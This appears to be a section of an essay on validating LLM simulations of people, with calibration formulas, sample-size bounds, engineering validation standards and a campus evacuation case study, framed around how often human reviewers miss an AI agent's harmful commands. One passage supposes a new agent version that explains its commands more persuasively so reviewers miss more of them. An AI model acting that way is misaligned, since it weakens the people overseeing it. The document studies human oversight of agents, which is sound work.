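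Role-play could also help estimate how much a simulation misses. Suppose clinicians and simulated users test the same chatbot separately. The clinicians find 15 kinds of failure, and the simulated users find 20, including 12 (80%) of the clinicians' 15. If the simulated users find 80% of all kinds of failure, there are 25 in total, and the two methods together have found 23. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of marked animals they recapture. The method will underestimate the total if failures that are hard for clinicians to find are also hard for simulated users to find, as a private code probably would be.

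## Correcting and validating simulations with human data

Researchers comparing clinicians with simulated users need only a little human data to estimate what the simulation misses. They can similarly use a few hundred real reviews to correct the miss rate from ten thousand simulated ones and to estimate how precise the corrected rate is. Most researchers instead use human data once, to show that the simulation resembles people, and then rely on the simulation alone.

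### Validate, then simulate

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe an approach they call "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Researchers compare a language model with people in a setting where human data exist. If the match looks good, they use the model in related settings without human data. To assess the match, some researchers check whether simulated experimental effects go in the same direction as in the human data. Others ask judges to tell simulated answers from real ones, or look at whether the model gives sensible reasons for its choices.

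In the largest test of the first kind, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant effect in its simulation would be practically no evidence that people show the effect.

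Hullman and colleagues draw on Ludwig and colleagues to set out when researchers could safely replace human answers with simulated ones. The first condition is that the model's training text doesn't contain the scenarios, since otherwise a good match on known scenarios is a poor guide to new ones. Researchers seldom check this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which tested its model on new scenarios.

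The second condition is that the simulation's errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose real reviewers miss 10% of harmful commands early in a session and 20% late in it, while simulated reviewers miss 15% throughout. The simulated average is right, but the effect of a long session has disappeared. Egami and colleagues showed that even when a language model's labels agree with human labels 90% of the time, such errors can bias an estimated effect by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals in their example contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

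Researchers can confirm the second condition only with human data from the new setting, and once they have those data, they no longer need to assume it.

Validate-then-simulate can be sound if its conclusions are limited to a set of scenarios defined in advance. Manning and Horton define a complete set, for instance by combining every number of players with every budget in an economic game. They test people on a random sample of these scenarios, use half of the sample to choose the best prompts, and measure the simulation's accuracy on the other half. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set. For reviewers, the set might be 20 kinds of command at five points in a session under three workloads, or 300 scenarios. The measured accuracy would not extend to other kinds of command.

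### How the correction works

Statistical calibration keeps the human answers in the estimate. Let Y be 1 if a real reviewer misses a case and 0 otherwise, and let f be the same for a simulated reviewer. For any set of cases,

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

This is only arithmetic, but the two terms on the right have very different costs. The first is cheap, because a program can run the simulation on all N cases. The second needs people, but a random sample of n cases is enough to estimate it. The corrected estimate is therefore

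(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

where the first sum runs over all the cases and the second over the sample.

Suppose simulated reviewers miss 11% of 10,000 cases. The company gives a random sample of 200 of these cases to real reviewers, who miss 18%. The simulated reviewers miss 10% of the same 200 cases, which is 8 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 11% + 8% = 19%.

The estimate is 19%, one point above the 18% that people missed, because the simulated reviewers did slightly better on the 200 cases than on all 10,000. This suggests that the sample was slightly easy, and the correction assumes that it was equally easy for people. The other 9,800 simulated cases affect the estimate only through this adjustment.

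An inaccurate simulation can make the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it. For example, if the simulated reviewers approved everything, they would miss 100% of the cases in both sets, and the estimate would be 100% − 82% = 18%, the same as the result from the human data alone.

### How much the simulation adds

To limit the loss of precision, researchers can give the simulation a weight λ:

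estimate = (human average) − λ × (simulated average on the sample − simulated average on all cases).

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. If the number of simulated cases is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

(σ<sub>Y</sub>² − 2λrσ<sub>Y</sub>σ<sub>f</sub> + λ²σ<sub>f</sub>²) / n,

where σ<sub>Y</sub> and σ<sub>f</sub> are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results and r is the correlation between them, case by case. The best weight is λ = rσ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>f</sub>. Substituting it leaves

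σ<sub>Y</sub>²(1 − r²) / n,

which is (1 − r²) times the variance from the human data alone. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

With r = 0.2, the variance falls by 4%, so 200 real reviews give the same precision as about 208 would without simulation. With r = 0.7, it falls by 49%, and the equivalent is about 392 reviews. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the example, which would be 5.3 percentage points without simulation.

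| Correlation r | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

At full weight, the simulation makes the estimate less precise unless r is above about 0.39.

The 200 shared cases also show r, the correlation between people's misses and the simulated reviewers' misses. People missed 36 cases and the simulated reviewers missed 20. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect both groups to miss three or four of the same cases. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about eight shared misses, and 0.7 to practically all 20, so 0.7 is close to the highest value possible with these miss rates.

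A simulation that gives each case a probability of being missed, instead of a yes or no, might do a little better. But there is a limit, because whether a particular reviewer misses a particular case is partly luck. Even a simulation that knew each case's true miss probability p would only reach

r² = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is the average miss rate. This is the same fraction that measures dependence between reviewers. It was 0.25 for the three reviewers who each missed 10% of hazards, so a perfect simulation of how hard each hazard is would reduce the variance by a quarter at most. To do better, it would also have to predict which reviewers are careless.

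Actual gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, as the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.35. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys, using 100 human responses to correct the simulation. Peng and colleagues' digital twins correlated with the people they simulated at about 0.2 on average, which would give a gain of about 4%.

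Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a similar formula to plan studies in which experts and a language model rate the same material. If a study would need 200 human ratings without the model, and r² is 0.7, then 65 human ratings are enough when the model rates 2,000 items. At least 60 human ratings are needed however many items the model rates. Kim also shows that fewer human ratings are needed if people rate more of the items for which the model predicts their ratings badly. For example, a company whose simulated reviewers predict people's decisions well for deletions but poorly for uploads could have its staff check proportionately more uploads. In Kim's examples, this reduces the number of human ratings by at most a further 12.9%.

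### Precise estimates of the wrong rate

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that researchers can use cheap simulated answers to detect small effects that human studies usually miss. In its example, replacing a sample of 100 people with 1,000 simulated people raises the chance of detecting an effect from about 50% to more than 99.9%.

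That calculation is correct for simulated people, but it applies to real people only if the effect is the same size in both, which is still in question. The 10,000 simulated reviews above give a miss rate of 11% with a margin of error of 0.6 points, but the corrected rate is 19%. Simulating another million reviews would only narrow the interval around 11%.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) addresses this false precision by limiting the number of simulated answers used in an estimate. Its method uses existing human data to find the largest number that still gives valid confidence intervals. A model that matches people badly may provide only as much information as a few dozen respondents, however many answers it generates. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the amount of human data a conventional statistical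 model would need to predict people's behavior as well as the language model does.

### When the correction fails

The corrected estimate is valid for the population, tasks and AI system covered by the human sample. Researchers can easily change one of these without noticing.

If the 200 cases went to online volunteers, the 8-point gap applies to those volunteers and may be different for night-shift workers. Statistical methods can reweight a sample to better match the target population, but only for differences that somebody has measured, and tiredness at four in the morning is unlikely to be one of them.

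The sampled tasks can also differ from the real ones. A manager who picks the 200 shared cases because they are quick to review gets a sample of easy cases. Planted commands may also be easier to spot than the harmful actions an agent really takes, and the result would then apply only to planted commands, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Updates to the AI system are probably the most common problem. Suppose a new version of the agent explains its commands more persuasively, and people start to miss more of them. The company reruns its 10,000 simulated reviews on the new version, gets 12%, and adds the old gap of 8 points. This is validate-then-simulate again, because it assumes the gap stayed the same. The 0.70 multiplier for simulated team effects has the same fault, since it applies a correction from one experiment to others.

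The margins of error also assume independent observations. Two hundred cases reviewed by four people contain much less information than 200 cases reviewed by 200 people, because one careless reviewer affects 50 results.

Finally, the correction applies only to the quantity measured in people. Correcting the average miss rate doesn't correct the rate of coincident failure. To correct that rate, two people have to review each case separately, with Y set to 1 only if both miss it. If both miss the same case 5% of the time, 200 cases yield about ten examples.

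Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to reliably estimate the gap between simulated and human results would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. With r = 0.2 and 200 reviews, they probably would, because the simulation saves them only eight reviews. Simulation is more attractive where each human observation is very expensive, as with licensed reactor operators, but only if it predicts operators' behavior well.

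### Errors too rare to sample

The correction does not help with the rarest errors. The rule of three applies to reviewers as well as chatbots: if they miss nothing in n independent trials, their miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that reviewers miss fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, an experimenter needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. If reviewers miss one, the requirement rises to about 4,750 trials.

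Anthropic's vendor used 1,053 testers with one planted command each, so a test of this claim would take nearly three times as many people. Using 30 people for 100 trials each would be cheaper, but the trials wouldn't be independent. In the extreme case where each person either always or never misses, the 3,000 trials provide only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%.

Calibration can't reduce these numbers. If people miss none of the shared cases, their results don't vary, so the correlation r is undefined and there is no way to tell whether the simulation predicts human misses.

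A simulation can still help to find failures by picking out cases that people are likely to miss. Testing people only on those cases requires an assumption about how often they miss the rest, and that assumption is itself a claim about rare human errors. For example, if the suspect cases are a tenth of the total, and people miss the others at most a tenth as often, then about 570 trials on the suspect cases without a miss would support the claim that people miss no more than one case in 1,000 overall. Without such an assumption, no way of dividing n trials between the two groups gives a better bound than 3/n.

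### Valid for what?

Researchers can validate a simulation only for particular purposes. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, use the older idea of operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose within its intended range of use. By their criteria, validation must test the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is supposed to inform. It must also use human data or preregistered experiments, rather than rely only on the impression that the output looks right. The results must hold up over several runs and, where possible, changes of settings.

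One review covered 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with one another to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether conversations were believable, and in some studies a language model made the judgement. About half used some objective comparison from outside the simulation, but they often compared the wrong thing. A study of how a social network's algorithm affects its users, for example, needs to show that simulated users share posts and form ties as real users do. It gains little from showing that the simulated posts are written in a realistic style.

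Most of the studies also reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to cost. In their example, one run of a simulation with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. The paper gives $500,000 rather than $100,000, apparently by mistake. Their literature search dates from March 2025 and one person classified the studies, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern. Xiao, Tong and colleagues' accident reconstructions did use repeated runs and historical data, but their validation was circular, which the three requirements don't explicitly rule out.

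Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, have a deeper objection, which would remain even if language models had no technical faults. A model is useful because it leaves things out. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. If F is the share of people who already own the product, the share who buy it next is

(p + qF)(1 − F),

where p stands for the influence of advertising and q for the influence of other owners. A researcher can change q and see what happens.

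In a thought experiment, Zeng and colleagues replace this equation with a hundred talking agents, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. The model's time steps are years, so one conversation has to represent a year of changing opinions. Without instructions, the agents may talk about the weather instead of the product. If the researcher tells them to discuss only the product, they are following a script. A rule that an agent buys after seeing six advertisements would work, but the agents would then have no reason to talk. Stony has to stay cautious, yet also be able to change his mind for believable reasons. And if sales rise too fast at the end, the researcher can't adjust a parameter like the equation's q and can only rewrite prompts. The agents are more lifelike than simple rules but still not human, and they explain less.

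In a rule-based model of reviewers whose attention fades over months of permission prompts, attention could fall by a fixed fraction with each prompt, and a researcher could fit that fraction to the drop in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5%. A language-model reviewer has no such number to fit, and adding a line to its prompt about a year in the job may have any effect or none. But a safety claim needs a correct prediction more than an explanation, and researchers can check a prediction against people without knowing why it came out right. Zeng and colleagues rate language models as weak for explanation and mixed for prediction. The lack of an explanation becomes a serious problem when conditions change, because a researcher who doesn't know why a simulation was right can't tell whether it will stay right.

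They do see some "comfort zones" for talking agents, where the conversation itself is what matters. These include role play for training and early prototypes that people discuss and revise.

### Thirteen thousand simulated guests

A project at an American university falls at least partly within those comfort zones. Li, Das and Shirado spent 16 months with staff who plan for campus emergencies. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) argues that a simulation can improve preparations without forecasting what will happen.

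The first version simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff saw no use for it because they couldn't check it against real rumours. The project then switched to simulating the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could observe. A version with 500 agents prompted the staff to ask about wheelchair users, bottlenecks and volunteers. When the simulation had 3,000 agents in a realistic stadium, the staff began to discuss where volunteers should stand, and they used recordings of it to train the volunteers.

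The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that their simulation had left out more than half of the crowd. Students were looking for their families, and the worst congestion was near the family seats. The final simulation had about 13,000 agents, including relatives. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while their movement around the stadium followed ordinary rules.

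The staff judged that this version matched a normal exit, which takes about 20 minutes, then asked what would happen in severe weather or after a bomb threat. In the simulated storm, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an extra exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The university formally reviewed whether the extra exit was feasible, and adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and new guidance for volunteers.

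Much of this value didn't depend on the simulated people being accurate. Seeing a simulation without families or disabled guests prompted the staff to mention them, and an obviously wrong simulation may even be better at prompting such comments. A training video can also be useful with the wrong number of people in it if it shows volunteers the kind of congestion to look for.

The 23% is different because it is a forecast, whatever the researchers call it. The only human data supporting it come from a routine exit, which the researchers had already observed before they built the final version. Li and colleagues call this transfer of trust from an ordinary situation to emergencies a "trust bootstrap", another case of validate-then-simulate. They acknowledge that people under threat may behave differently and that nobody has tested whether the changes make anyone safer. A feasibility review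 was a sensible response to such a number, since engineers can check an exit before anyone relies on it, but the new emergency procedures had no comparable check.

### More evidence for higher stakes

Engineers have faced the same question with simulations of physical systems, and some of their standards call for more evidence when the stakes are higher. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of medical devices such as blood pumps. The user first states the context of use, or exactly what the model is for. The risk of relying on the model then depends on how much its result influences the decision, compared with other evidence, and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A higher risk calls for more thorough validation. If the developers can't provide it, they may have to give the model a more modest use. According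 to Mondaq (2024), US Food and Drug Administration guidance on device simulations also starts with the question of interest, the context of use and the model's risk.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), NASA-STD-7009B, grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It too bases a simulation's criticality on how much the simulation influences a decision and on the consequences of that decision. The current version has two separate assessments. The first covers the model itself, including where its data came from and how well developers validated it. The second covers a particular set of results: whether the model suits this use, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are and how much they change when the assumptions do. A simulation that passed the first assessment years ago can therefore still fail the second.

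Neither standard sets thresholds for simulated reviewers, but the same reasoning leads to very different requirements for the company whose simulated reviewers missed 11% of cases.

| Use of the simulated miss rate | If it is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing two of ten screen designs to test on people | The company wastes a test or overlooks a good design | Several runs, and signs that the simulation ranks similar designs as people do |
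| Letting the agent work on files with hourly backups | Staff lose up to an hour's work | The 200 shared cases, with a corrected rate and its margin of error |
| Making a reviewer the last safeguard for a customer database | Customers' data are lost or stolen | Trials with the actual reviewers, shifts and agent version, enough of them to support the claimed rate directly |

In the last row, the human trials provide nearly all the evidence, and the simulation mainly helps choose cases for them. If the claim is one miss in 1,000 and the company can't run 3,000 trials, then by the standards' logic it should change the use rather than accept weaker evidence. The company could let the reviewer approve only reversible actions, or delay every bulk export by a day so that a second person can stop it. Either change makes a missed action less harmful, so the company can accept a higher miss rate, which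 takes fewer trials to establish.

Simulating people probably requires more caution than simulating the usual subjects of these standards. An engineer who takes a model of blood flow slightly beyond the tested conditions can rely on the laws of physics, but there are no comparable laws for a simulated reviewer. The vendor of a commercial language model may also replace the version on which the company validated its reviewers, and the validation would then apply only to the old version. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard, along with an appendix on how to write statements of use.

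One of NASA's rules would take almost no effort to adopt. Under an earlier version of the standard, quoted in NASA's software engineering handbook, users had to document whatever they had done to check a model, and say so clearly if they had done nothing. A safety case that relies on simulated reviewers might then have to state that they had not been compared with the organization's own night shift.
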